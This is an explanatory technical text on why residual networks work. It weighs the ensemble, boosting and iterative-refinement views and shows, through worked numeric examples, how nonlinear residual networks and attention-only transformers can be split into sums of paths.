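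Abdi and Nahavandi credit the large number of paths, which they count as 2ᵏⁿ for n blocks of k functions, since each function can be on or off. But switching on two functions in the same block does not create a path through both. At each block, a path either goes through one of the k functions or bypasses them all, which gives (k + 1)ⁿ paths. The 14-layer network, with six blocks of ten functions, therefore has 11⁶ paths, or about 1.8 million. A 110-layer network has about ten billion times as many. If the two networks are nearly equal in accuracy, the number of paths can't explain why residual networks work.

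Width is a simpler explanation. Xie, Girshick and colleagues point out that summing parallel two-layer branches is the same as using one block with a wider hidden layer. If the last layers of two branches multiply hidden values B₁ and B₂ by weights A₁ and A₂, their outputs add up to A₁B₁ + A₂B₂, which is what a single layer with both sets of weights computes from both sets of values. The branches in the 8- and 14-layer networks have two layers each, so the 14-layer network is, apart from details of normalization, an ordinary residual network with hidden layers ten times as wide. The experiment shows that width can replace much of the depth, as the shallow, wide networks of Wu and colleagues also suggested, but it gives no evidence that the parallel functions act as an ensemble by voting.

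### Residual networks as boosting

Boosting is an ensemble method that does not need independent members. It trains weak classifiers one after another, each concentrating on examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and adds up their weighted outputs. This looks more like a residual network, where each block adds its output to what earlier blocks produced.

Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, made the comparison exact. They attach a temporary linear classifier to the state before and after each block. Let oₜ be the score from the classifier at depth t and αₜ a scaling number, with α₀ = 0. The contribution of one block is then

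hₜ = αₜ₊₁oₜ₊₁ − αₜoₜ

Adding these contributions cancels every intermediate score, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the final score is left, multiplied by its scaling number, so the network's output equals the sum of the contributions divided by that number. The identity holds for any choice of temporary classifiers, and it would hold for a plain network too, since it only writes a final value as a sum of successive changes. It therefore can't show by itself that residual networks are ensembles.

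The substantial result is that small improvements from each block can accumulate to give a low training error. Suppose each block closes at least a fixed fraction γ² of the remaining gap between the squared correlation of scores with labels and its maximum of 1, and a further condition on successive scores holds. Then the training error after T blocks is at most e^(−Tγ²/2). With γ = 0.3, this bound is about 11% for 50 blocks and 1% for 100.

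The guarantee applies to networks trained one block at a time with the paper's algorithm, BoostResNet. On CIFAR-10, a 25-block network trained this way reached 82.1% test accuracy, compared with 90.0% when all blocks were trained together in the ordinary way. Further ordinary training raised the boosted network to 88.1%. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, the boosted network reached 93.8%, and further training raised it to 96.8%, the same as the ordinary network. Useful residual networks can therefore be built from successive weak improvements. The gap on CIFAR-10 suggests that blocks trained together learn something they don't learn when trained in sequence, although Huang, Ash and colleagues attribute it to overfitting by an unsuitable design. They also say that a residual network is not a simple weighted ensemble, because it boosts internal features rather than predicted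 labels.

### Iterative refinement

Greff and colleagues describe iterative refinement as a process in which the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of each feature and the later blocks correct it. A new level of representation begins only at the next stage. If A is the value a feature is approaching and aₖ is its value after block k, they require the average of aₖ − A over many images to be zero. An estimate can be far off for a particular image, but it should not be consistently too high or too low.

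They tested this on a 50-layer network with 5,000 ImageNet images. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage systematically underestimated its features. The evidence is suggestive but not very strong, because batch normalization already pushes a block's average addition towards zero. The true target is also unknown. If the stage's final output is used instead, the spread would shrink even if the blocks added unrelated random amounts, because fewer additions remain after each successive block.

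Greff and colleagues reproduce a more concrete example, a visualization from other researchers. Among the nine image patches that most strongly activated one filter after the first block of a stage, three showed light sources and six showed shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed highlights, so the filter had become more selective without switching to a different feature.

Jastrzębski and colleagues approached refinement through the loss. If h is the state before a block and F(h) is what the block adds, then for small additions

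L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The loss L falls if F(h) points against the gradient ∂L/∂h, so training should favour blocks whose additions do this. In effect, each block takes a step of gradient descent on the state, while the weights stay fixed. The researchers measured the cosine between F(h) and the gradient in four types of residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was negative for all blocks, and most negative for the later ones. For the last blocks of the 110-layer network it was around −0.1. This alignment is weak, but two random vectors of the same dimension as the state (4,096) would typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016.

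Other measurements are also consistent with a gradual process. When Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose in small steps. Many of the images that the last five blocks corrected were borderline, meaning that a change of less than 10 percentage points in probability would alter the answer. They also ran the final block 20 more times, scaling down its output to keep the state from growing out of control. Accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 of them, so the gain was roughly five images, and loss on the test set increased.

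If later blocks all did the same job, they could share one set of weights. Sharing weights alone, within each stage from the fifth block on, led to poor results. With separate normalization for each repetition, a 110-layer network with shared weights had an error of 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for an unshared 38-layer network with about the same number of parameters and 6.13% for the unshared 110-layer network. Repeating a block is useful, but blocks with their own weights do better, so the later blocks are not simply copies of one refinement step.

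### Telling refinement from an ensemble

Refinement explains why a residual network tolerates reordering as well as deletion, since blocks that read and write the same features can swap places. Greff and colleagues add that a network may still come to depend on a particular order of refinements, so they expect shuffling to cause moderate damage.

A small calculation shows where the two accounts differ. Suppose an estimate starts with an error of 1, and each of three blocks removes half of the error it receives. The blocks remove 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which leaves 1/8. Without the first block, the other two receive larger errors and remove 1/2 and 1/4, leaving 1/4. If the blocks were independent members with fixed contributions of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, removing the first would leave 5/8. If all three blocks instead took the original state as input, independent members would still leave 1/8, but refining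 blocks would each remove 1/2 and overshoot to an error of −1/2.

| Intervention | Independent members | Refining blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a block | Later blocks add the same as before | Later blocks add more, to make up for the loss |
| Let all blocks of a stage read the same state | No change | The corrections overshoot |
| Run the last block again | Its contribution counts twice | It makes a further, smaller correction |

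Final accuracy after a deletion can't distinguish the ensemble account from the refinement account, because redundant ensemble members and compensating blocks can both keep it high. It is more useful to compare what the later blocks add before and after the deletion. Jastrzębski and colleagues found some support for refinement by repeating the final block, but the effect was small and required rescaling.

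The interactions that Yan and colleagues found are evidence against independent ensemble members. They also do not fit a series of very small refinements, which would interact mostly at low orders. But refinement is supposed to happen within stages, and ResNet-18 has only two blocks per stage. A fairer test would switch the 18 blocks in one stage of the 110-layer network on and off in every combination, which would take about 262,000 runs per image, four times as many as for ResNet-34.

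Both accounts can also be partly true. Jastrzębski and colleagues note that blocks that follow the negative gradient resemble gradient boosting, which fits each new member to the negative gradient of the loss. But a standard boosted member receives the original input, whereas a residual block receives the current estimate and can adjust for what earlier blocks have done.

Some deep image networks can therefore be said to behave like ensembles, in the sense that many blocks make overlapping contributions and accuracy declines gradually as blocks are removed. This redundancy does not justify treating the 2ⁿ paths as separate predictors, or attributing the network's accuracy to the cancellation of their errors. Yan and colleagues call the path view "structural rather than functional", which is accurate for the networks they tested. The paths describe how the blocks are connected, but separate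 measurements are needed to find out what each block contributes to a prediction.

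## Can a nonlinear network be split exactly into paths?

If every block of a residual network were linear, we could split the network exactly into paths. A linear function satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), so we can divide a block's input into pieces and follow each piece separately. A network of L linear blocks is a sum of 2ᴸ terms, one for each path, as in the expansion of (1 + a)³ earlier. Real blocks contain rectifiers, normalization or attention, which do not satisfy this equation. For example, a rectifier gives max(0, 1 − 2) = 0, but max(0, 1) + max(0, −2) = 1.

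Veit and colleagues derived their paths from a nested formula that is exact for nonlinear blocks too, but the formula doesn't divide a block's response among the paths that lead into the block. Assigning an output to each path requires an additional rule, and different rules give different outputs.

### A two-block example

Suppose a network's state is a single number and its input is 1. The first block always adds −2, and the second adds max(0, h), where h is the number it receives. After the first block the state is 1 − 2 = −1, so the second block adds max(0, −1) = 0 and the output is −1.

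Now suppose we compute an output for each path by sending a signal through that path's blocks alone. The path that skips both blocks gives 1, the path through only the first gives −2, the path through only the second gives max(0, 1) = 1, and the path through both gives max(0, −2) = 0. These add up to 0, but the network's actual output is −1. The totals differ because the second block gives 0 when it runs once on −1, as it does in the network, but gives a total of 1 when it runs separately on 1 and on −2.

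We could instead approximate the second block by a straight line, using a first-order Taylor expansion. At the input, 1, max(0, h) has value 1 and slope 1. On this line, lowering h by 2 lowers the second block's write from 1 to −1, which gives an output of 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. This is wrong in the other direction, because the first block moved the state across the rectifier's bend at 0.

### Adding up the actual writes

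The simplest exact decomposition is the one given at the beginning, where the final state equals the input plus everything the blocks added. In the example, that is 1 + (−2) + 0 = −1. He and colleagues note that the only exceptions in the 2016 design are the few blocks that change the shape of the data.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that the number of terms in this sum grows only linearly with depth. A 54-block network has 55 terms rather than 2⁵⁴.

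Each term is what a block added for this input with all earlier blocks running, not the effect of removing the block. In the example, the first block wrote −2, and subtracting that from the output of −1 gives 1. Removing the block actually gives 2, because the second block then receives 1 and adds 1. We also can't tell from the terms why a block wrote what it did, or what it would have written otherwise.

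### Expanding the Jacobian

The full set of 2ᴸ terms appears exactly in a different object, the Jacobian. This is the matrix of output sensitivities, and each entry gives how fast one output number changes as one input number changes slightly. For a block y = x + f(x), the Jacobian is I + J. The identity matrix I comes from the bypass, and J is the Jacobian of f. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is a product:

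(I + J_L) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

We can multiply out the brackets as long as we keep the matrices in order. For two blocks, (I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. For L blocks, there are 2ᴸ products, one for each path. The path that goes through only blocks 1 and 3 contributes J₃J₁. The expansion is exact as long as each block has a derivative at the state it receives.

Veit and colleagues sampled these products when they sent the gradient through some blocks and past the others. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out the correspondence term by term and concluded that these gradient paths are components of a derivative, not independent routes by which the network computes its output.

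This is because each J depends on the state its block receives, which depends on all the blocks before it. In the example, the term J₂ belongs to the path that skips the first block, but its value is the slope of the second block at −1, a state the first block produced. That slope is 0 because the rectifier is flat at −1, and J₁ is 0 because the first block adds the same number whatever it receives. The Jacobian is therefore 1, all of it from the path that skips both blocks. The paths through the first block contribute nothing to the Jacobian, although removing that block would raise the output from −1 to 2.

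The split is also valid only near the input where we compute it. If we use the Jacobian at input 1 to predict the output at input 3, we get −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, but the real output is 2. The prediction is wrong because the second block receives a positive number once the input passes 2, so its slope becomes 1 and the Jacobian doubles.

The expansion is still useful for studying training. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) grouped the products by path length in a network of 48 feedforward blocks with random initial weights. Paths through few blocks accounted for most of the Jacobian's magnitude. Multiplying every write by β scales a path through k blocks by βᵏ, so a small β shrinks long paths most. With β = 1/√48, a one-block path keeps 14% of its magnitude and a five-block path keeps 0.006%.

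Everett describes a tradeoff between preserving rank and letting layers build on each other's results. A long product of J matrices loses rank, so the output responds to fewer and fewer independent directions of change in the input. The identity matrix in each bracket restores the lost directions. If the blocks are weak, nearly all directions survive, but the layers hardly build on each other and the network resembles an ensemble of individual layers. Stronger blocks let the layers build on each other, but rank then declines with depth. The rank at initialization predicted which networks would train on CIFAR-10. It is less clear what the path lengths imply for a trained network's outputs, since a block can have a large effect on the output and almost no gradient, like the first block in the example.

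### A Taylor expansion around the input

Dherin and Munn wanted a formula for the output itself. Their Residual Expansion Theorem covers networks in which a number λ multiplies every write, so that a block computes x + λf(x). For two blocks, the final state is

x + λf₁(x) + λf₂(x + λf₁(x))

The last term is the difficult one, because f₂ acts on a sum. If f₂ is smooth, we can replace it by its value and slope at x:

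f₂(x + λf₁(x)) = f₂(x) + λf₂′(x)f₁(x) + terms with λ² and higher powers

Here f₂′(x) is the Jacobian of f₂ at x, and multiplying it by f₁(x) gives the change in f₂'s output when its input moves by f₁(x). Substituting this into the final state gives

x + λ[f₁(x) + f₂(x)] + λ²f₂′(x)f₁(x) + O(λ³)

A third block adds λf₃(x) and λ²f₃′(x)[f₁(x) + f₂(x)] in the same way. Repeating the step for n blocks gives the theorem:

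x + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ fⱼ′(x)fᵢ(x) + O(λ³)

For 54 blocks, the expansion has 54 terms with λ and 1,431 with λ². All of these terms are evaluated at the same point x, the encoded input, unlike the actual writes and the Jacobian products.

O(λ³) denotes a remainder of at most some constant times λ³ once λ is small enough. The theorem doesn't give the constant, which depends on the blocks, the input and the depth. In the two-block example, the expansion is exact for small λ but wrong for larger λ. With scaling, the network's true output is 1 − 2λ + λ·max(0, 1 − 2λ), while the theorem's terms give 1 − λ − 2λ². The two agree up to λ = 1/2, where the first block brings the state to 0 and the rectifier's slope changes. From then on, the true output is 1 − 2λ. At λ = 1, the network gives −1 and the expansion gives −2. Adding more terms would not correct this, because all higher derivatives of the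 rectifier at 1 are zero.

The blocks in Dherin and Munn's experiments contain rectifiers, so they do not meet the smoothness condition. Many language models use smooth activation functions, but these can also bend sharply, and the first few terms of a Taylor expansion around a distant point may then approximate them poorly.

### Scaling blocks by depth

Dherin and Munn use this expansion to argue that very deep networks need normalization or small writes. The expansion has at least C(n, k) terms with λᵏ, and C(n, k) is about nᵏ/k! when n is much larger than k. If λ is 1 and all terms are about equally large, the total can grow exponentially with depth. With λ = 1/n, the factor nᵏ cancels, so the terms with λᵏ total about 1/k! at any depth. With λ = 1/√n, their total still grows with depth, as n^(k/2)/k!.

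They tested these values on CIFAR-10 in networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 blocks, and obtained these test accuracies:

| Factor on each write | Batch normalization | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| 1 | No | 85.2% | Training failed | Training failed |
| 1/n | No | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| 1/√n | No | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

The 1,000-block networks had half as many channels as the others, so the last column is not fully comparable. Scaling clearly makes it possible to train without normalization. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n does worse than 1/√n because it suppresses the higher-power terms too much.

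The success of 1/√n is hard to reconcile with the counting argument, though. If all the terms had similar sizes and pointed in the same direction, their total at 1,000 blocks would be (1 + 1/√1000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹³, and the network should have been untrainable. If the terms instead point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add, and the squared length of the total is only about (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, below 2.72 at any depth. So the directions of the terms matter as much as their number. Everett lists arguments for 1/√n that do not rely on counting paths, such as keeping gradients stable and letting training settings carry over between networks of different depths. Many of the largest language models nevertheless keep the factor at 1 and rely on normalization.

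### Does the theorem verify the ensemble view?

In their abstract, Dherin and Munn say that their formula "verifies this ensemble perspective" and proves that adding depth is equivalent to enlarging the ensemble. This fairly describes the terms with λ, since they are the one-block models described earlier and we could run each separately.

Each term with λ², by contrast, contains fⱼ′(x)fᵢ(x), the slope of one block applied to the output of another. A freestanding network with two blocks would compute something like fⱼ(fᵢ(x)). Dherin and Munn point out this difference but still call the sum an ensemble of more complex models. In the example, f₂(f₁(1)) is max(0, −2) = 0, while the derivative term is −2. That −2 corrects another term in the sum, f₂(1) = 1, and has no meaning as a separate prediction. Adding a block to a network of n blocks therefore adds one new shallow model and n corrections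 to it, one for each earlier block.

At order λ³, the terms no longer match paths. Expanding f₂ one step further gives ½λ³f₂″(x)[f₁(x), f₁(x)], where f₂″ is the second derivative of f₂. This term uses the first block twice, which no path does, and it involves only two blocks even though it is third order in λ. A network of two smooth blocks has four paths, but its expansion in λ generally has infinitely many terms.

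A more basic objection is that the theorem holds for every residual network with smooth blocks. This includes the linear network in which each of 54 blocks doubles its input, where the average path, weighted by contribution, goes through 27 blocks. Because the theorem holds whether short or long paths dominate, we can't use it to determine which kind of network training produces. For that, we have to measure the sizes of the terms. In the two image networks that Yan and colleagues measured, low-order terms did not dominate.

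Training may not favour the small writes that would make the one-block models dominate. In a 16-block network, Dherin and Munn found that test accuracy rose as λ increased from 0 to 1/√n, and training failed at every larger value they tried. Of the networks that trained, the most accurate was furthest from the limit where only the one-block terms matter, although a larger λ also strengthens those terms.

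### Jet expansions

An expansion around the input has a single reference point, which may be far from the state a late block receives. Chen and colleagues allow several reference points by replacing a block with a weighted mixture of jets. A jet is the Taylor polynomial of a function around a chosen point, cut off at a chosen degree.

Suppose a block f receives a + b, where a came along one route and b along another. We choose two weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and sum to 1, and write

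f(a + b) = w₁f(a + b) + w₂f(a + b)

This step changes nothing by itself. We then expand the first copy around a and the second around b. We treat the first expansion as the path where a enters the block, and the second as the path where b enters it. Repeating this at every block and at the output layer gives 2ᴸ terms plus a remainder that contains all the polynomial approximation error.

In the example, the second block receives 1 + (−2). The straight line around 1 predicts a write of −1, and the flat line around −2 predicts 0. With equal weights, the predicted write is −1/2, the output is −1.5 and the remainder is 1/2. If we give all the weight to the expansion around −2, the predicted write is 0 and the output is exactly −1.

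Chen and colleagues prove that for a rectifier such weights exist for almost every input, so a residual network whose only nonlinear parts are rectifiers has an exact expansion with straight lines. But the right weights change with the input. For an input of 3, the second block receives 3 + (−2) = 1, so all the weight has to go to the expansion around 3. To choose the weights, we need to know the sign of the sum, which depends on both routes. The interaction between the two blocks has therefore moved from the terms into the weights.

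If the weights are fixed, a remainder is usually left. Raising the degree of the polynomials does not necessarily shrink it, because the point a still differs from a + b by b however many terms are added. Chen and colleagues therefore describe jet expansions as ways to rewrite a network, not as approximations to it. The equation is exact because they define the remainder as whatever the other terms leave over, which would work for any choice of terms. An expansion's usefulness depends on how small its remainder is, or on whether its terms are informative.

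There is some evidence for both. In tests on three language models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, expansions made for particular sentences gave output scores that pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's own. The average cosine similarity over 100 sentences was mostly between 0.85 and 1. This is a lenient test because cosine similarity ignores the size of the scores.

When Chen and colleagues applied selected short paths to the entire vocabulary, without any text, they expected large remainders, since a model does much more than predict each token from the one before it. The paths still suggested roles for individual MLPs. In Llama-2-7B, paths through two different MLPs favoured "-ing" as the next token, and removing these MLPs lowered its score by 14.6 and 9.7. OLMo-7B had a similar MLP, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.58. Such terms can hint at what to test,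 but their size doesn't reliably measure what a component contributes.

### Inclusion and exclusion

The remaining approach is inclusion–exclusion, which does not divide a block's response to a sum. Yan and colleagues used it to measure interactions by comparing subnetworks and subtracting the effects of smaller sets of blocks. The subtraction is essential because a plain sum of subnetwork outputs counts shared parts repeatedly. In ResNet-18, the plain sum of all 256 outputs was about 79 times as large as the real output.

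Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, applied this method to whole transformer layers. Let R₁₂ be the final state when layers 1 and 2 both run, R₁ and R₂ the final states when only one of them runs, and R₀ the untouched input. The connected component of the two layers is

U₁₂ = R₁₂ − R₁ − R₂ + R₀

In the example, R₁₂ = −1, R₁ = −1, R₂ = 2 and R₀ = 1, so U₁₂ = −1 + 1 − 2 + 1 = −1. Writing out the four runs shows what this number measures:

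U₁₂ = f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x)

This component is the change that the first layer causes in what the second layer writes. In the example, the second block would add 1 on its own but adds 0 after the first block, so the component is −1. It would be zero if the second layer wrote the same thing regardless of the first.

The complete output is the untouched input, plus the effect of each block alone, plus the connected component:

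1 + (−2) + 1 + (−1) = −1

This is correct, and it needed no derivatives, no small writes and no choice of weights. The earlier attempts to give each path its own term differ from it in only one place:

| Blocks on the path | Separate path outputs | Taylor expansion | Inclusion–exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First only | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | −2 | −1 |
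| Sum | 0 | −2 | −1 |

A lemma in the proofs of Yan and colleagues explains the difference between −2 and −1. Suppose each block's write is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The connected component is the average, over all settings of both factors, of how strongly the effect of one factor depends on the other. In the example, this dependence is −2 while the first factor is below 1/2 and 0 above that, where the rectifier receives a negative number, so the average is −1. The Taylor term is −2 because it uses the dependence when both factors are 0 and assumes that it stays constant as the factors increase to 1.

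Yan and colleagues used the same lemma to prove that, in a network with smooth blocks scaled by λ, a component of k blocks shrinks at least as fast as λᵏ as λ goes to 0, so high-order components fade first. The proof doesn't cover their trained networks, which contain rectifiers, but scaling the writes to a tenth of their normal size reduced the average order in ResNet-18 from 5.0 to 1.1. Like the Residual Expansion Theorem, the proof applies only to small λ and doesn't determine which orders dominate at λ = 1.

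For three layers, the connected component is

U₁₂₃ = R₁₂₃ − (R₁₂ + R₁₃ + R₂₃) + (R₁ + R₂ + R₃) − R₀

To find the component for a set of three layers, we take the run with all three, subtract the runs with two, add back the runs with one, which have been subtracted too often, and subtract the input. Larger sets follow the same pattern of alternating signs. When we add up the components of all sets, every run with m ≥ 1 missing layers has a total coefficient of (1 − 1)ᵐ = 0, so only the complete run remains. This works for any table that lists one output for each set of layers, whether or not the outputs come from a neural network, so an exact split is not evidence that the layers operate in groups.

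To see what a three-layer component means, add a third block to the example that also computes max(0, h). The real output remains −1. If we pair each run that includes the third block with the same run without it, the formula becomes

U₁₂₃ = f₃(R₁₂) − f₃(R₁) − f₃(R₂) + f₃(R₀) = 0 − 0 − 2 + 1 = −1

Every term on the right is a write of the last block under different conditions, and Kim and Lim show that this is true for any number of layers. The second block raises the third block's write from 1 to 2 when the first block is absent, but does not raise it when the first block is present. The three-way component of −1 is the loss of that increase, which neither the individual effects nor the pairs account for.

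To compare components between layers, Kim and Lim divide each component's length by the length of the last layer's actual write. The ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a fraction of that write. In the two-block example, the second block writes 0 while the component is −1, so the ratio would be infinite without the small constant they add to the denominator. For neighbouring pairs of layers in seven trained language models, the ratio averaged between 0.52 and 0.80.

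A component of k layers takes 2ᵏ runs, so a component of six layers takes 64. An exact split may also need many components. In ResNet-18, the 128 largest of the 255 components, chosen separately for each image, reproduced the network's top category for only 88% of images.

Many of the runs also give layers inputs that never occur in normal use. In the three-block example, the blocks actually write −2, 0 and 0, but inclusion–exclusion describes the same output with eight terms of size 1 or 2 that largely cancel. In a trained network, a layer may respond erratically when earlier layers are missing, and the component includes this response even if the layer behaves quite differently in the intact network.

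## How is a transformer written out as a sum of paths?

An attention head is easier to expand than most nonlinear blocks because only one of its steps is nonlinear, the one that sets how much the head takes from each position. If we record the result of that step and hold it fixed, the rest of the head is linear, so we can multiply out the whole network into a sum with one term per path. Elhage and colleagues used this expansion to read parts of what a model computes directly from its weights.

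"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies small models that have attention but no MLPs, and it leaves normalization and biases out of the equations. A typical model had 12 heads per layer. Each head used vectors of 64 numbers internally, and the residual stream had 12 × 64 = 768 numbers at each position.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

A head has four weight matrices. Three turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, each with 64 numbers. The score for taking information from position j to position i is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j. The softmax turns the scores for position i into proportions that add to 1. The table of these proportions for all positions is the head's attention pattern, A. For each position, the head uses the proportions as weights to average the values. The fourth matrix, the output matrix, turns this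 average into 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream.

The query and key matrices only ever act together, as do the value and output matrices, so two products describe the whole head:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

write at i = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The first line determines which positions the head attends to, and the second determines what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues call the first calculation, traced back to the tokens, the QK circuit. They call the second, traced from the tokens to the logits, the OV circuit.

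We can separate the two by running the model twice on the same text. We save all the attention patterns from the first run and reuse them in the second instead of computing new ones. With the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the token embeddings, and they exactly equal the logits from the first run because the patterns are the same.

This expansion differs from the Jacobian expansion because a derivative would also include how a small change in a token alters the attention patterns. It is closer to the jet expansion for rectifiers, where the weights account for the interaction between blocks. Here the attention patterns account for the interaction between tokens, and they must be recomputed for each new text.

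### One layer

Let A ⊗ W stand for mixing the positions according to A and multiplying the vector at every position by W. With W_E for the token embedding and W_U for the unembedding, a one-layer model computes

logits = W_U (I + Σₕ Aₕ ⊗ W_OVʰ) W_E

where the sum runs over the heads h. Multiplying out the brackets gives

logits = W_U W_E + Σₕ Aₕ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

With 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms. The first is the direct path, which runs from the token embedding to the output without passing through any layer. It moves no information between positions, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one. A model with no layers would consist of this term alone. In a model with layers, this term often accounts for word pairs that more general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

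Each of the other terms belongs to one head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the head's QK and OV circuits are each a table of 50,000 × 50,000, or 2.5 billion, entries. The QK table gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one. The OV table gives the change in every next-token logit if the head attends to a given earlier token. Together they describe patterns of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams.

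Because the two tables are separate, a head can make mistakes. Suppose it helps to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table lets both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table lets "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Neither table contains all three words, so the head also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". The researchers found many such errors. They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied, raising the logit of whatever token they attended to, though they consider their measure of copying imperfect.

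The tables don't fully determine the prediction. The effect of a skip-trigram also depends on the rest of the text, because a fixed amount of attention is divided among the tokens. If "keep" has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0, "keep" gets 88% of the attention. If a third token with a score of 4 appears, the share of "keep" drops to 12%, although its entries in both tables are unchanged.

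### Two layers and virtual heads

A second layer adds another bracket:

logits = W_U (I + Σ₂ A ⊗ W_OV)(I + Σ₁ A ⊗ W_OV) W_E

Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ run over the heads of the first and second layers. For two layers of 12 heads, multiplying out gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms:

| Term | Number | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 1 | Embedding to output |
| Single heads | 24 | Through one head in either layer |
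| Virtual heads | 144 | Through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head |

A virtual attention head is the combination of two heads in which the later one moves what the earlier one moved. If the two heads have patterns A₁ and A₂ and OV matrices W₁ and W₂, then

(A₂ ⊗ W₂)(A₁ ⊗ W₁) = A₂A₁ ⊗ W₂W₁

The composition of two heads, called a virtual head, has the same form as an ordinary head, with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head carries information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already carry information from that distance. The 144 virtual heads have no weights of their own, so training can't adjust one without changing a real head, and each real head is part of 12 virtual heads.

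The product W₂W₁ is an example of virtual weights, which are the output weights of one component multiplied by the input weights of another. They connect the two components directly. Even distant layers are connected this way, but the virtual weights may be close to zero. A head reads and writes only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so two heads can easily use different parts of the stream and have almost no effect on each other.

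The number of terms grows exponentially with depth. If each layer has 12 heads, a path can go through any one of them or skip the layer, so L layers give 13ᴸ terms, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 12 layers. Of these, C(L, k) × 12ᵏ combine k heads. Because 12 of the 13 options at each layer go through a head, the average path in a 12-layer model goes through about 11 layers, compared with half the blocks in the image networks. These counts don't measure how much each path contributes.

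### Removing terms above a chosen order

To find out whether the virtual heads mattered in a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues needed to remove them while leaving the real heads in place. No single vector inside the network corresponds to a virtual head, so they couldn't just set one to zero. They ran the model several times on the same text instead:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
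2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's write, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Every head now reads only the token embeddings, and the output contains only the direct path. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Add the writes saved in run 2 to the stream, and save the new write that each head computes. The output now contains the direct path and the single-head terms. Record the loss.
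4. Repeat, each time adding the writes saved in the previous run. Every further run allows paths through one more head.

Suppose each layer has one head and each position holds a single number. With the attention patterns fixed, the first head multiplies its input by 0.5 and the second by 0.2. For an input of 1, the output is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, which is the sum of 1 from the direct path, 0.5 and 0.2 from the two heads, and 0.1 from the virtual head.

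| Run | Writes added to the stream | Output | Writes saved for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1 | 0.5 and 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1.8 | Not needed |

In run 3 the second head reads 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so its new write of 0.3 contains the virtual head's 0.1. The output doesn't include that part until run 4. The difference in loss between runs 3 and 4 gives the contribution of all virtual heads together.

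In the trained model, this difference was small. The single-head terms mattered much more, especially those of the second layer. The method attributes to the virtual heads only what they add beyond the single heads, so any shared benefit counts towards the single heads. Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

### Attention without residual connections

Nine months earlier, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had derived the same sum of paths in *Attention is not all you need* to study what happens to a transformer without residual connections or MLPs. Every path then goes through a head in every layer, so its overall pattern is a product of attention patterns, one from each layer. Attention takes weighted averages over positions, and repeated averaging makes the positions more alike. Their keys become more alike too, which strengthens the averaging.

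They proved that if the positions are already similar enough, each layer reduces the difference between them to at most a constant times its cube. With a constant of 1, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to at most 10⁻³, then 10⁻⁹ and then 10⁻²⁷ in three layers. This effect is called rank collapse because every position ends up with the same vector, so the table of all positions has rank 1. When they removed the residual connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models, the positions rapidly became nearly identical.

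*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) interprets residual connections as leaving some factors out of the product of attention patterns, which shortens the chain of averages. The path that skips every layer preserves all the differences between positions.

Dong and colleagues concluded that transformers behave like ensembles of shallow networks, and cited the 2016 result for image networks. To test this, they trained six-layer models to memorize random labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points. They then predicted the answers from random samples of paths that all had the same length. Paths through one layer gave accuracies above 0.8 for memorizing, 0.6 for sorting and 0.65 for the convex hull, while longer paths did little better than guessing.

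This shows that the short paths carry usable information by themselves. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the models relied "almost exclusively" on them, because the long paths could still correct the sum of the others. The path formula also uses the attention patterns that the full network produces, so a path through only one head, in layer 6, may use a pattern that depends on all five earlier layers.

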